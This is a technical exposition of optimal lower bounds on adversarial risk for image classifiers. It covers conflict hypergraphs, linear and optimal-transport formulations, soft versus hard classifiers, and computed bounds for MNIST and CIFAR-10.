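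In 2019 Bhagoji and colleagues observed that the attacker needs a much larger ℓ2 budget to force random guessing on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, and concluded that the CIFAR-10 classes are better separated. That comparison favours CIFAR-10, because ℓ2 distance adds up differences over all the pixel values and CIFAR-10 images have almost four times as many. An ℓ2 budget of 4.0 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by 0.072, while a budget of 3.0 on an MNIST image changes each by 0.107. Conflicts appear at a smaller change per value on CIFAR-10. They also appear at a smaller ℓ∞ budget, about 0.2 compared with 0.5.

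### Why 0.5 is the end of the scale in ℓ∞

At an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.5, the bound is 50% for every image dataset with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. Two pixel values differ by at most 1, so no two images are more than 2ε = 1 apart, and every pair conflicts. The attacker can set every pixel to 0.5, which changes no pixel by more than 0.5 and turns every image into the same uniform grey.

On MNIST the bound rises from almost 0 to 50% over a narrow range of budgets just below 0.5. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is their largest difference at any single pixel, and the digits are nearly black and white. If one pixel is inside a stroke in one image and on the background in the other, the distance is close to 1, however alike the images are elsewhere. In the 10,000-image subset of MNIST, no two images of different digits are closer than 0.88, so the first conflict comes at half that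 distance, a budget of 0.44. Photographs have many intermediate shades, so two of them can be similar at every pixel. Conflicts on CIFAR-10 therefore begin at smaller budgets, and the bound rises more gradually.

### At the usual budgets, the bound is zero

The bound for cats against dogs is still 0 at five times the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (0.031). For cats against horses, it stays at 0 until about eight times the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On MNIST, it stays at 0 until an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.5, which is above the common budgets of 0.1 and 0.3. The two-class bound is therefore 0 at the budgets researchers use, so some classifier labels all of these images correctly under every permitted attack.

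This also holds beyond the chosen pairs. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched whole training sets for the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which contains photographs from some of the classes in the larger ImageNet collection.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Budget at which the first conflict appears | Usual budget |
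|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

When the budget is below the value in the third column, no images from different classes conflict, so the bound is exactly zero for every pair of classes and every subset of these images. SVHN has the smallest margin, a factor of 1.5. Its figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images: two copies of one image with different labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet also has a few such images. An image that appears under two labels makes the bound positive even without an attacker, but it forces only one error in the whole set.

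Yang and colleagues also measured the distance from each test image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distances were slightly larger than those between training images in the table, ranging from 0.110 on SVHN to 0.812 on MNIST.

When there are no conflicts, a classifier can attain the bound by giving every input the label of the nearest image in the dataset. Suppose the attacker moves an image x to x′, at most ε away. Any image of another class is more than 2ε from x, so by the triangle inequality it is more than ε from x′. The nearest image to x′ therefore has the right label. When there are conflicts, the same rule can do badly, as it did on the six points.

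Yang and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of classes, using a score for each class that changes only gradually with the input. They conclude that the benchmarks do not force a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and note that the optimal transport papers support this by also finding a bound of zero at typical budgets. The conclusion holds for the images in the datasets, but extending it to the distributions they came from requires assuming that the classes stay as far apart in uncollected images. Pydi and Jog doubt this assumption for strong attackers, so they recompute the bound with Gaussian noise around each image.

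A bound of zero also means that conflicts between these images cannot explain the errors of trained networks at the usual budgets. The best network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fails on about a quarter of attacked test images. None of these failures is caused by a training image of another class that the attacker could make identical to the test image, since that requires a distance of at most 0.063 and the closest training image of another class is 0.220 away.

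## What changes when there are more than two classes?

With two classes, the optimal adversarial risk depends only on which pairs of points the attacker can turn into the same input, and a hard classifier, which gives each input a single label, can achieve it. With three classes, the risk may also depend on which triples the attacker can turn into the same input, and a classifier may do better by randomizing its answers.

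### Three points

Suppose there are three equally likely points u, v and w, each the only member of its class. A soft classifier gives every input a probability for each label, and its error on a point is one minus the probability of the correct label. In effect, it draws a label at random after the attacker has chosen the input. Let q_u be the lowest probability it gives u's label at any input the attacker can reach from u, and define q_v and q_w in the same way. The adversarial risk is then 1 − (q_u + q_v + q_w)/3.

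Let u, v and w be equally likely points from three different classes, and let q_u be the lowest probability the classifier gives to u's correct label under attack, with q_v and q_w defined the same way. If u and v conflict, the attacker can move both to the same input. The probabilities of their two labels there add up to at most 1, so q_u + q_v ≤ 1. Suppose every pair conflicts but the attacker cannot move all three points to one input. Adding the three constraints gives 2(q_u + q_v + q_w) ≤ 3, so the risk is at least 1/2. A soft classifier attains this value by giving two labels a probability of 1/2 each wherever their points can meet, and giving a label probability 1 wherever only its point can be moved. A hard classifier can only assign probabilities of 0 or 1, so it can classify at most one of the three points correctly under attack, and its risk is at least 2/3.

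Suppose three equally likely points come from three different classes, and the attacker can move all of them to the same input. The probabilities that a classifier assigns to the three labels there add up to at most 1, so even a soft classifier has a risk of at least 2/3. Always predicting the same one of these classes achieves this bound.

| Conflicts among three equally likely points | Best soft classifier | Best hard classifier |
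|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| one pair | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| two pairs | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| all three pairs, no common input | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| one input common to all three | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The fourth row resembles rock, paper, scissors. One hard classifier predicts u where u and v can meet, v where v and w can meet, and w where w and u can meet. Another makes the opposite prediction in each place. An attacker who knows which one is in use can make it misclassify all three points, so each has a risk of 100%. If a fair coin picks between them after the attacker has moved, the risk is 50%, because the attacker can't know which classifier it will face.

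Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, and García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, found this example independently. For points with unequal probabilities, the lowest risk is 1 − max(p_u, p_v, p_w, 1/2) without a common input and 1 − max(p_u, p_v, p_w) with one, so the common input matters only if every point has a probability below 1/2. Dai and colleagues omit the "1 −", so the formulas they present as losses are actually accuracies. As losses, they would mean that a common input lowers the error on three equally likely points from 1/2 to 1/3, even though it only gives the attacker more options.

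### Triangles and cubes

In the ℓ2 norm, the attacker can bring three points together exactly when some ball of radius ε contains all of them. For an equilateral triangle with side s, the smallest such ball has radius s/√3. Each pair conflicts when s ≤ 2ε, and all three points meet when s ≤ 1.73ε. Randomness therefore helps when s is between 1.73ε and 2ε.

In a right or obtuse triangle, the smallest ball containing all three points has the longest side as its diameter, so the adversary can move all three to a common input as soon as the two farthest apart conflict. Only acute triangles can have three conflicting pairs and no common input, and only over a narrow range of budgets. By Jung's theorem, any three points at most 2ε apart fit in a ball of radius 1.155ε, so a budget 15.5% larger is always enough to move them to a common input.

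Dai and colleagues tested this kind of geometry with 1,000 points from each of three round Gaussian clouds in the plane, centred at distance 3 from the origin. If the centres are evenly spaced, they are 5.2 apart, so two centres conflict once the budget reaches 2.6, and all three conflict at once from a budget of 3. They compared the optimal risk with that of a hard classifier that either splits the plane into three sectors or always gives the same answer. With a variance of 0.05, the two risks matched up to a budget of 2.5, after which the hard classifier's was higher. When they counted only pairwise conflicts, the best soft classifier classified most points correctly with a probability of about one half.

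The fourth row of the table cannot occur in the ℓ∞ norm, because the ball around a point is a cube and each coordinate can be treated separately. If several points are pairwise at most 2ε apart, their largest and smallest values in each coordinate differ by at most 2ε, so the value halfway between these two is within ε of every point's value. Combining the halfway values gives an input that the attacker can reach from every point. Like the midpoint of two images, this input is a valid image.

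For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1.73) form an equilateral triangle with side 2. With a budget of 1, an ℓ2 attacker can bring any two of them together but not all three, because the smallest circle containing all three has radius 1.155. An ℓ∞ attacker with the same budget can move all three to (1, 0.87).

### The conflict hypergraph

Dai and colleagues extend the three-point calculation to any finite dataset with K classes. They build a conflict hypergraph whose vertices are the data points. Its hyperedges are the sets of one or more points, all of different classes, that the attacker can turn into one common input. A hyperedge therefore has at most K points, and every nonempty subset of it is also a hyperedge. Points of the same class do not constrain one another, because the same answer is right for both.

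Let p list the probabilities of the points, and let q list the probabilities with which a classifier gets them right under attack. The matrix B has a row for each hyperedge and a column for each point, with a 1 where the point belongs to the hyperedge and a 0 elsewhere. The best achievable accuracy under attack is the value of a linear program:

maximise p·q subject to q ≥ 0 and Bq ≤ 1.

R*_ε is one minus this maximum when soft classifiers are allowed. It is also a lower bound for hard classifiers, which are a special case of soft ones.

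Every classifier satisfies the constraints. The points in any hyperedge share an input z, and each point's q is at most the probability of its label at z. The points have different labels, and the probabilities at z add up to 1, so the q values in the hyperedge add up to at most 1.

Conversely, any q that satisfies the constraints comes from some classifier. At each input z, this classifier gives each class the largest q among the points of that class that the attacker can move to z, or zero if there are none. The points that supply these values can all reach z, so they form a hyperedge and their q values add up to at most 1. Any leftover probability goes to an arbitrary class. Wherever the attacker moves a point, the classifier then gives the point's label a probability of at least its q.

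With two classes, the hyperedges are single points and conflicting pairs, and the program gives the same answer as the smallest vertex cover. The points with q = 0 form the cover.

### The attacker's program

Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. Here the dual assigns a weight z_e to each hyperedge e:

minimise the sum of all z_e subject to z ≥ 0 and Bᵀz ≥ p.

The constraint requires the weights z_e of the hyperedges containing a point to sum to at least that point's probability. Given a solution, the attacker picks, for each hyperedge e, one input that all of its points can be perturbed to, and moves at most z_e of each point's probability there. The constraint ensures that the attacker can move all of the probability this way. Since a hyperedge has at most one point of each class, any single answer at the shared input is correct for at most z_e of the probability.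 No classifier's accuracy against this attack can therefore exceed the sum of the weights.

Dai and colleagues write that the attacker sends each point to a common input with probability "at least" z_e divided by the point's probability. That must be "at most", because if a point's z_e values sum to more than its probability, "at least" would make the attacker's probabilities for that point add up to more than 1.

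For the three equally likely points with no common input, the best weights are 1/6 on each pair, which sum to 1/2. The attacker moves each point to one of its two meeting places with equal probability. If the three points have a common input, a weight of 1/3 on the whole group is enough.

If the probabilities of u, v and w are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 instead, the attacker can put weight 0.4 on the pair u, v and 0.2 on the pair u, w. The total is 0.6, so the best accuracy under attack is 60%. Always answering with the class of u achieves this. The weight on v is 0.4, which exceeds its probability of 0.3, so by complementary slackness, a general property of linear programs, every optimal classifier has zero accuracy on v under attack.

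An attacker can sometimes cause more errors by pairing points from different classes than by grouping as many classes as possible. Suppose that ε is 1 and that three lines run out from a centre at equal angles. Each line has one point at distance 0.5 from the centre and another at distance 2.4. The three inner points belong to classes 1, 2 and 3, and the outer points on the same lines belong to classes 2, 3 and 1. If the attacker moves all three inner points to the centre, none are left to pair with the outer points, and a classifier can get four of the six points right. If the attacker instead pairs each inner point with the outer point on its line, no classifier can get more than three right.

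### When randomness helps

A hard classifier can protect a set of points exactly when no two of them conflict. Its lowest risk is therefore one minus the largest probability of any conflict-free set, and hyperedges of three or more points do not affect it. Dai and colleagues point out that finding the most probable such set is NP-hard in general, while the linear program for soft classifiers is tractable when the hypergraph is small enough to list.

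With two classes, the hard and soft classification problems have the same optimal value, by the slicing argument that also proves Strassen's theorem. A threshold t drawn at random between 0 and 1 defines a hard classifier that answers class 1 wherever the soft classifier gives class 1 a probability of at least t. On average, these hard classifiers do as well as the soft one, so at least one of them is no worse.

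With three classes, one could lay the label probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, draw t, and answer with the label whose segment contains t. On the triangle of points, with the labels in the order u, v, w, the segment for v runs from 1/2 to 1 where u and v meet, and from 0 to 1/2 where v and w meet. So no value of t, except possibly 1/2, gives the correct label for v in both places.

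However, randomness can at most halve the lowest achievable risk. A hard classifier can be built from the best soft one by giving up every point that the soft classifier gets right with a probability of at most 1/2. Any two of the remaining points have q values that add up to more than 1, so they do not conflict, and the hard classifier can protect them all. Each abandoned point already contributed at least half of its probability to the soft classifier's risk, so the hard classifier has at most twice that risk. This matters for comparisons with trained networks that give a single label, since the lowest risk they could reach lies between R*_ε and 2R*_ε.

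The factor can come close to two. Suppose ten points from ten different classes are the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle, and are all 1.9ε apart in the ℓ2 norm. Any two points can be perturbed to the same input, but no three can. The best soft classifier errs half the time, and the best hard classifier errs nine times in ten.

Randomness can help in ℓ∞ as well, although three points are not enough. Let ε be 1 and take five equally likely points in the plane:

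| Point | Position | Class | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, −2) | 1 | b, e |
| b | (4, −1) | 2 | a, c |
| c | (4, 1) | 1 | b, d |
| d | (2, 2) | 2 | c, e |
| e | (0, 0) | 3 | d, a |

The conflicts between the five points form a ring. Adding the constraints q_a + q_b ≤ 1, q_b + q_c ≤ 1 and so on, one for each pair of neighbours, shows that the q values total at most 5/2, so the best soft classifier errs half the time. The best hard classifier can protect only two of the five points, so it errs three times in five. By the theory of perfect graphs, no set of fewer than five points in ℓ∞ produces a gap between soft and hard classifiers.

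The result for two classes depends on a fixed limit on how far the attacker can move an input. Suppose the attacker can instead move an input any distance, with a penalty of 1.5 per unit, and the risk is the classifier's error minus this penalty. Let two equally likely points of different classes lie at 0 and 1. With a hard threshold at 1/2, the attacker incurs a penalty of 0.75 to cause an error of 1, so the risk is 0.25, and no other hard classifier does better. A soft classifier that gives the class at 1 a probability equal to the input's position has zero risk, because moving a point by x raises its error by x but adds a penalty of 1.5x. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves a general result of this kind, that when perturbation size is penalized, any deterministic classifier can be mixed with a second classifier to get a lower adversarial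 risk.

### Covering the classes

The conflict hypergraph requires a finite dataset. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim's formulation also covers continuous distributions and many kinds of attacker. It begins with the attacker moving first.

Let μ_i be the distribution of class i scaled by the class's probability, so that all the μ_i together have a mass of 1. The attacker moves each μ_i to an altered distribution μ̃_i. The best response is to answer, at each input, with the class that has the most mass there. Its accuracy is therefore the sum, over all inputs, of the largest class mass. This sum is also the total mass of the smallest distribution λ that covers every μ̃_i, meaning that λ puts at least as much mass as μ̃_i on every set. So the attacker solves

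minimise λ(X) + Σ C(μ_i, μ̃_i) subject to λ ≥ μ̃_i for every class i.

Here λ(X) is the total mass of λ, and C is the cost of moving μ_i to μ̃_i. For an attacker with a budget, C is zero if no mass moves farther than ε and infinite otherwise. R*_ε is one minus the minimum. García Trillos and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes, the attacker loses nothing by moving first, as in the two-class case.

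They call this a generalised barycenter problem. The ordinary Wasserstein barycenter is a kind of average of several distributions of equal mass, chosen to minimise the transport cost from them. Here the classes can have different masses, each needs to fill only part of λ, and the aim is to make the mass of λ small by overlapping the classes. With two classes, the mass of λ is 1 minus the mass on which the altered classes overlap, so the attacker maximises the overlap, as before.

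### Transport among many classes

The covering distribution λ splits into parts according to which classes each part covers. One part covers only class 1, another covers classes 1 and 2 together, and so on for every non-empty set of classes. For each such set A, let π_A be a coupling that groups mass from the classes in A, with one input from each class. A group is allowed only if the attacker can move all its inputs to one common input. The attacker minimises the total mass of all the couplings while using all the mass of every class exactly once.

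This is a multimarginal transport problem, in which a coupling joins more than two distributions. For a finite dataset it is the same as the attacker's linear program, where z_e is the mass of group e. In the linear program, the total weight of the groups containing a point can exceed that point's probability, while in the transport problem the two must be equal. Both problems still have the same value, because the attacker can remove any excess by dropping the point from part of a group's mass, and the rest of the group still shares an input.

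Ten classes have 1,023 non-empty subsets and therefore 1,023 linked couplings. García Trillos and colleagues also prove an equivalent form with a single coupling of K distributions. Each draw from this coupling fills K slots, and each slot holds a random labelled data point with probability 1/2 and is otherwise empty. The cost of a draw is the best accuracy under attack on the dataset made up of its points, each with weight 1/K. The attacker chooses how the slots depend on one another to minimize the average cost. Twice this minimum is the best accuracy under attack on the whole dataset. The empty slots allow groups of fewer than K points.

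For the three equally likely points with no common input, the attacker can seat all three together half the time and leave the table empty otherwise. The best accuracy on a full table is 1/2, so the average cost is 1/4, and doubling it gives 1/2. The other formulations give the same values:

| | Three pairs, no common input | One common input |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | each q is 1/2 | the q values add up to 1 |
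| Covering distribution λ | mass 1/6 at each of three inputs | mass 1/3 at one input |
| Single coupling, average cost | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Best accuracy | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| R*_ε | 1/2 | 2/3 |

With two classes, the empty seats are unnecessary, and the problem reduces to García Trillos and Murray's coupling of the data with a copy of itself.

García Trillos and colleagues warn that general-purpose solvers may become too slow beyond four classes. But the attacker only has to consider groups of at most K points, and *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation further by leaving out the larger groups.

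### From prices to a classifier

The dual of the transport problem assigns a value g_i(x) to each input x of class i. It maximises the average value over the data, subject to the values in any allowed group adding up to at most 1. For a finite dataset, these are the q values of the linear program. At an input z, the best robust classifier gives class i a probability equal to the largest value among the class i points within ε of z, or zero if there are none. García Trillos and colleagues first published a version of this formula that could give negative probabilities, and later corrected it.

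The transport plan gives the attack, which moves the points in each group to a common input. The classifier and the attack form a saddle point, so neither the classifier nor the attacker can gain by changing strategy alone. On the triangle of three points, a hard classifier can never be part of a saddle point, because some other rule always does better against the attacker's best response.

When the attacker's cost is smoother than a fixed budget, the classifier subtracts the cost of reaching the point z from each dual variable before taking the maximum. García Trillos and García Trillos show that the same kind of duality holds for losses other than the error rate.

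### Existence for many classes

For a finite dataset, an optimal soft classifier always exists because the linear program has a solution. With continuous distributions and a fixed budget, the optimal prices may not exist as continuous functions, and the highest price within ε of z may not be a measurable function of z. In *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023) prove that some Borel measurable soft classifier still attains the optimal adversarial risk, for any number of classes and any class distributions. Their result holds in any complete metric space whose bounded sets have compact closure, including ordinary d-dimensional space.

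The attacker's cost function jumps from zero to infinity at distance ε, which complicates the proof. García Trillos and colleagues therefore replace it with a sequence of continuous cost functions that increase towards it. The dual problem has an optimal solution for each of these, and they show that taking the limit gives a best classifier for the original problem that is still Borel measurable.

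With two classes, almost every threshold of a best soft classifier gives a best hard one, so a Borel measurable hard classifier attains the optimum. Earlier results for closed balls guaranteed only a universally measurable classifier. Thresholding fails with three or more classes, and the theorem does not guarantee a best hard classifier there. One still exists for a finite dataset, because there are only finitely many sets of points to protect.

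García Trillos and colleagues also show that open and closed balls still give the same optimal risk at all but countably many budgets. When the optimal risks are equal, every classifier that is optimal for closed balls is also optimal for open balls.

Bungert and colleagues proved that an optimal classifier exists for open balls with two classes by taking unions and intersections of classifiers' regions. This method does not carry over easily to more classes, because adjusting the label probabilities one class at a time can make them add up to more than 1. Their formula for the risk as error plus perimeter still applies. For a soft classifier, the perimeter term is the average amount by which the attacker can lower the probability of the right label. On the triangle of three points, the best soft classifier is always right without an attacker, so its whole risk of 50% comes from this term.

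## How are bounds computed for all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10?

For a finite dataset, the linear program over the conflict hypergraph gives R*_ε exactly, but it needs a constraint for every group of images from different classes that the attacker can perturb to the same input. A candidate group has at most one image from each class, so the number of candidates is found by adding one to each class size and multiplying the results. The CIFAR-10 training set has 5,000 images in each of ten classes, which gives about 10^37 candidates, including about 1.1 billion pairs and 15 trillion triples.

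At small budgets, most candidate groups have no common input, and the program can ignore them. But on small datasets, García Trillos and colleagues found that the number of larger groups grows very rapidly once the budget passes sharp thresholds. Researchers therefore compute lower and upper bounds on R*_ε rather than its exact value.

### Finding the groups

Every subset of a group is itself a group, so one can build large groups from small ones. The algorithm of García Trillos and colleagues merges two groups that differ in a single image and checks whether some input is reachable from every image in the merged set.

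In ℓ∞ the check is trivial, because images that conflict in pairs always share an input. In ℓ2 the images must fit in a ball of radius ε. Dai and colleagues test this with a formula that uses only the distances between the images. If D is the table of squared distances, the sphere through all the points has radius r, where

r² = 1 / (2 · 1ᵀD⁻¹1)

and 1 is a column of ones. For two points at distance s this gives s/2, and for an equilateral triangle with side s it gives s/√3.

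This sphere is the smallest ball around the points only if its centre is a weighted average of them with no negative weights. In an obtuse triangle, for instance, the centre lies outside the triangle, so one weight is negative. When any weights are negative, Dai and colleagues drop those points and use the sphere through the rest. That works for three points but can fail for four. For the points (−1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1.1, 0) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), the rule drops the last two and returns a radius of 1, although the third point lies outside that ball. The correct radius is 1.0045. Accepting such a group could push the computed bound above the true R*_ε. Checking all the smaller groups first prevents this, because the first three points already fail at a budget of 1.

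### Leaving out the large groups

The simplest way to shrink the program is to keep only the constraints for groups of at most m images. Removing constraints cannot lower the best accuracy, so the truncated program still gives a valid lower bound on the error.

Dai and colleagues show that the truncated program exactly solves a game in which the attacker chooses the altered input and a list of m classes that includes the correct one, and the classifier sees both. When m = 1, the list contains only the correct class, so the error is zero. When m = 10, it contains every class, so the game is the original one. If three equally likely points from different classes can be altered to the same input, a list of two classes rules out at least one of them, so the best error is 1/2 instead of 2/3.

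The truncated bound inevitably becomes loose at large budgets. Giving every image a probability of 1/m of being classified correctly satisfies every constraint on groups of up to m images, so the truncated bound never exceeds 1 − 1/m. This limit is 50% for pairs, 67% for triples and 75% for quadruples, while the true value for ten equal classes can reach 90%.

García Trillos and colleagues bound the loss from truncation by taking the attacker's best plan and splitting every group that is too large. A group of three images with weight w, for example, becomes three pairs with weight w/2 each, so its total weight rises from w to 1.5w. In general, splitting a group of k images into groups of m multiplies its weight by k/m. The truncated bound is therefore below R*_ε by at most

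Σ (k/m − 1) · W_k, summed over all k > m,

where W_k is the total weight that the best plan gives to groups of k images. For three equally likely points with a common input, W_3 is 1/3 and the formula gives 1/6, which is exactly the difference between 2/3 and 1/2. Truncation is therefore harmless if the best attack rarely merges more than m classes. Computing W_k, however, requires solving the full program.

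### Why millions of triples can change nothing

Dai and colleagues found 3 million triples and 10 million quadruples in the full CIFAR-10 training set at an ℓ2 budget of 3. Adding them to the program did not change the bound computed from pairs alone. At a budget of 4, there were about 100 times as many larger groups as pairs, and the bound still did not noticeably change.

The program with pairs only always has a best solution in which every q, the probability that the classifier gets an image right under attack, is 0, 1/2 or 1. Any best solution can be turned into one of this form by raising every q above 1/2 and lowering every q below 1/2 at the same rate, stopping at 1 and 0. No pair's total ever exceeds 1, because an image with q above 1/2 conflicts only with images whose q is below 1/2. The accuracy can't change either, because if it fell, a small push in the opposite direction would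 raise it, and the original solution would not have been the best.

In such a solution, if an image is at 1, every image it conflicts with is at 0. A larger group can therefore violate its constraint only if it contains three images at 1/2, which form a triple that violates its own constraint. Those three images must also have been at 1/2 before the push. So if adding the triples leaves the pair bound unchanged, the pair bound is exactly R*_ε, however many classes there are. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, the triples left the bound unchanged, so it is the exact optimum for the 50,000 training images, up to the solver's precision, and adding quadruples could not change it.

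Dai and colleagues find the same pattern in the MNIST solutions. At small budgets, the distribution of q is the same with and without triples. At larger budgets, many images have q near 1/2, but few of them belong to a triple with a common input.

### An upper bound from a random order

A lower bound on R*_ε is more useful alongside an upper bound. Any conflict-free set of images gives an upper bound, because a hard classifier can be correct on the whole set even under attack. The largest such set is too hard to find, but the Caro–Wei theorem guarantees a fairly large one, and Dai and colleagues generalise the theorem to weighted images.

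Give each image v a weight w_v, and draw images repeatedly at random with probabilities proportional to their weights. Protect an image if it comes up before every image it conflicts with. Two conflicting images can't both be protected, and v is protected with probability w_v divided by the total weight of v and the images it conflicts with. Some conflict-free set therefore has probability at least

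Σ p_v · w_v / (w_v + total weight of the images in conflict with v),

where p_v is the probability of image v and the sum runs over images with positive weight. One minus this sum is an upper bound on the error of the best hard classifier, and so also on R*_ε.

The upper bound depends on the weights. In the earlier example of six points on a line with a budget of 0.5, equal weights give an upper bound of 44%, but the true value is 33%. Using the q values from the linear program as weights gives exactly 33%. Dai and colleagues likewise use the solution of the pair program as weights.

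If that solution contains only 0, 1/2 and 1, the upper and lower bounds agree when each image at 1/2 conflicts with exactly one other image at 1/2. An image at 1 is certain to be protected, because everything it conflicts with has weight zero. An image at 1/2 counts as half right in the lower bound, while in the upper bound its chance of protection is 1/(1 + h), where h is the number of other images at 1/2 that it conflicts with. The gap between the bounds therefore grows with h.

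In the ten-class problems, the two bounds are close at small budgets. The upper bound starts to rise sharply at a budget of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. Below those budgets, the best hard and soft classifiers must perform almost equally well, since the risks of both lie between the bounds.

### Combining 45 two-class bounds

Ten classes form 45 pairs, and the fast two-class algorithm can find the optimal risk for each. To combine the results, Dai and colleagues use a weaker attacker, who must choose the hint of two classes after seeing the label but before seeing the image. Let a_ij be the optimal risk for classes i and j alone, and let s_ij be the share of class i that the attacker assigns to the pair {i, j}. For equally likely classes, the bound is

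(1/10) · max Σ a_ij s_ij,

where s is symmetric and each of its rows adds up to 1. Finding the best s is a maximum-weight coupling of the classes with themselves.

This bound can be very loose. Suppose the classes are the digits 4, 7 and 9, all equally likely, and the two-class risk is 10% for 4 against 9 and for 7 against 9, and zero for 4 against 7. If the 9s that resemble 4s are different images from the 9s that resemble 7s, an attacker who sees the images can use both groups in full, and the three-class risk is 13.3%. An attacker who sees only the label has to divide the 9s between the two pairs without knowing which digit each one resembles, which gives a bound of 6.7%.

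At a budget of 3 on MNIST, the pairs 4–9 and 7–9 have much higher risks than all the others. At a budget of 4 on CIFAR-10, the hardest pairs are bird–deer, bird–frog and frog–deer, in that order. Cats and dogs, which people might expect to be hardest to tell apart, are not among these three pairs, probably because ℓ2 distance depends more on overall colour and brightness than on shape.

Dai and colleagues measured how long each bound takes for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4 on ten processors:

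| Bound | Running time |
|---|---|
| Groups of up to 2 images | 188 seconds |
| Groups of up to 3 images | 10,414 seconds (2.9 hours) |
| Groups of up to 4 images | unfinished after a day |
| 45 two-class bounds combined | 328 seconds |
| Caro–Wei upper bound | 192 seconds |

They describe the combined two-class bound as needing the least computation, although here it took longer than the pair program. The 45 problems ran one after another but could run in parallel. The two-class method has the advantage at larger budgets, where it still finishes and the general-purpose solver does not.

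### The values

Dai and colleagues also solve three-class problems, where triples are the largest possible groups, so the answer is exact. They use 1,000 images per class with an ℓ2 attacker, taking the digits 1, 4 and 7 from MNIST and planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. For both datasets, the bound from pairs equals the exact value until the risk passes about 40%. With a second set of classes that were less alike, the risk rose more slowly, but the bound from pairs matched the exact value in the same way.

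For the three digits, they also report the optimal risk on the full training set and on the test set:

| Budget (ℓ2) | All training images | 1,000 training images per class | Test set (about 1,000 per class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| 3.5 | 25.9% | 22.8% | 21.8% |
| 4 | not computed | 40.8% | 39.9% |

These figures also give a lower bound on the ten-class risk. The digits 1, 4 and 7 make up 31% of the MNIST training images, and adding more classes can't make them easier to classify. The ten-class optimum on the training set is therefore at least 3.4% at a budget of 3 and at least 8.1% at 3.5. The true values are probably well above this, because the two hardest pairs both include the digit 9, which this bound leaves out. By the same argument, the ten-class optimum at a budget of 2 is at least 0.14%, or about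 85 of the 60,000 images, although Dai and colleagues give it as 0.

The distances between images explain why CIFAR-10 needs larger budgets. On MNIST, the average distance from an image to the nearest image of another class ranges from 4.33 for the digit 1 to 7.07 for the digit 0, so conflicts typically begin at half that distance, with budgets between 2.2 and 3.5. On CIFAR-10, it ranges from 8.22 for deer to 10.91 for trucks, which gives budgets between 4.1 and 5.5. A small distance does not by itself imply a high risk. The digit 1 has the closest neighbours but is not in either of the hardest pairs, possibly because many 1s are close to the same few images, each of which can be matched only once.

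For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each, Dai and colleagues computed only the truncated bounds. Adding constraints for larger groups again made no difference. They could compute bounds only for a limited range of budgets, so this result does not cover budgets at which images from many classes can be perturbed into the same image.

### Trading exactness for speed

A linear program solver becomes slow when the list of groups is long. García Trillos and colleagues therefore also solve the attacker's truncated problem with a version of the Sinkhorn algorithm, which is widely used in optimal transport. They add an entropy term, scaled by a parameter η, that favours spreading the weight over many groups. The best weight of each group then has an explicit form:

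weight = exp[ (sum of the prices of its images − 1) / η ].

The prices play the role of q. They all start at zero, and the algorithm repeats one correction:

1. Add up how much weight the groups put on each image and compare it with the image's actual probability.
2. Choose the class with the largest mismatch, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. Raise or lower each price in that class by η times the logarithm of the actual probability divided by the weight used.

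The loop stops when the total mismatch is small. A rounding step then scales down the weight of any image that has too much and assigns any missing weight to single-image groups. The rounded plan is a real attack, so its total weight gives a valid lower bound on R*_ε for any η. García Trillos and colleagues say skipping the rounding hardly changes the value, but the bound is then no longer strictly guaranteed.

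To come within δ of the best truncated value, the algorithm needs a number of operations proportional to

m² K² · (number of groups) · log(Kn) / δ²

for K classes of about n images. Halving the error therefore quadruples the work, but the work grows only in proportion to the number of groups. For ten classes of 100 images, with groups of up to three, the worst case is of the order of 100³ steps, compared with 100⁹ for linear programming.

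This guarantee requires a very small η. For an error of 0.01 in that problem, the formula in the proof gives an η of about 0.0001, but the algorithm becomes numerically unstable when η is below about 0.01. García Trillos and colleagues therefore set η near 0.01, where the theorem no longer guarantees an error that small. In their experiments, the Sinkhorn values were always below those of the linear program, though usually close. Dai and colleagues prefer direct solutions because an entropic method reaches the true value only as η goes to zero.

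On MNIST and CIFAR-10, García Trillos and colleagues tested ten classes of 100 images each, with both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attackers. The bounds from pairs and from triples were nearly identical up to a risk of 30%. At larger budgets, they stopped the linear program with triples early, while the Sinkhorn method could still finish. In a smaller test with four classes of 50 images each, they could solve the full program. The pair bound matched the full program's value up to a risk of 30% in almost every case. Above 30%, the largest discrepancies were in ℓ∞, as the geometry of the two norms would suggest. They consider this range unimportant because a risk of 20% already suggests that the budget is too large.

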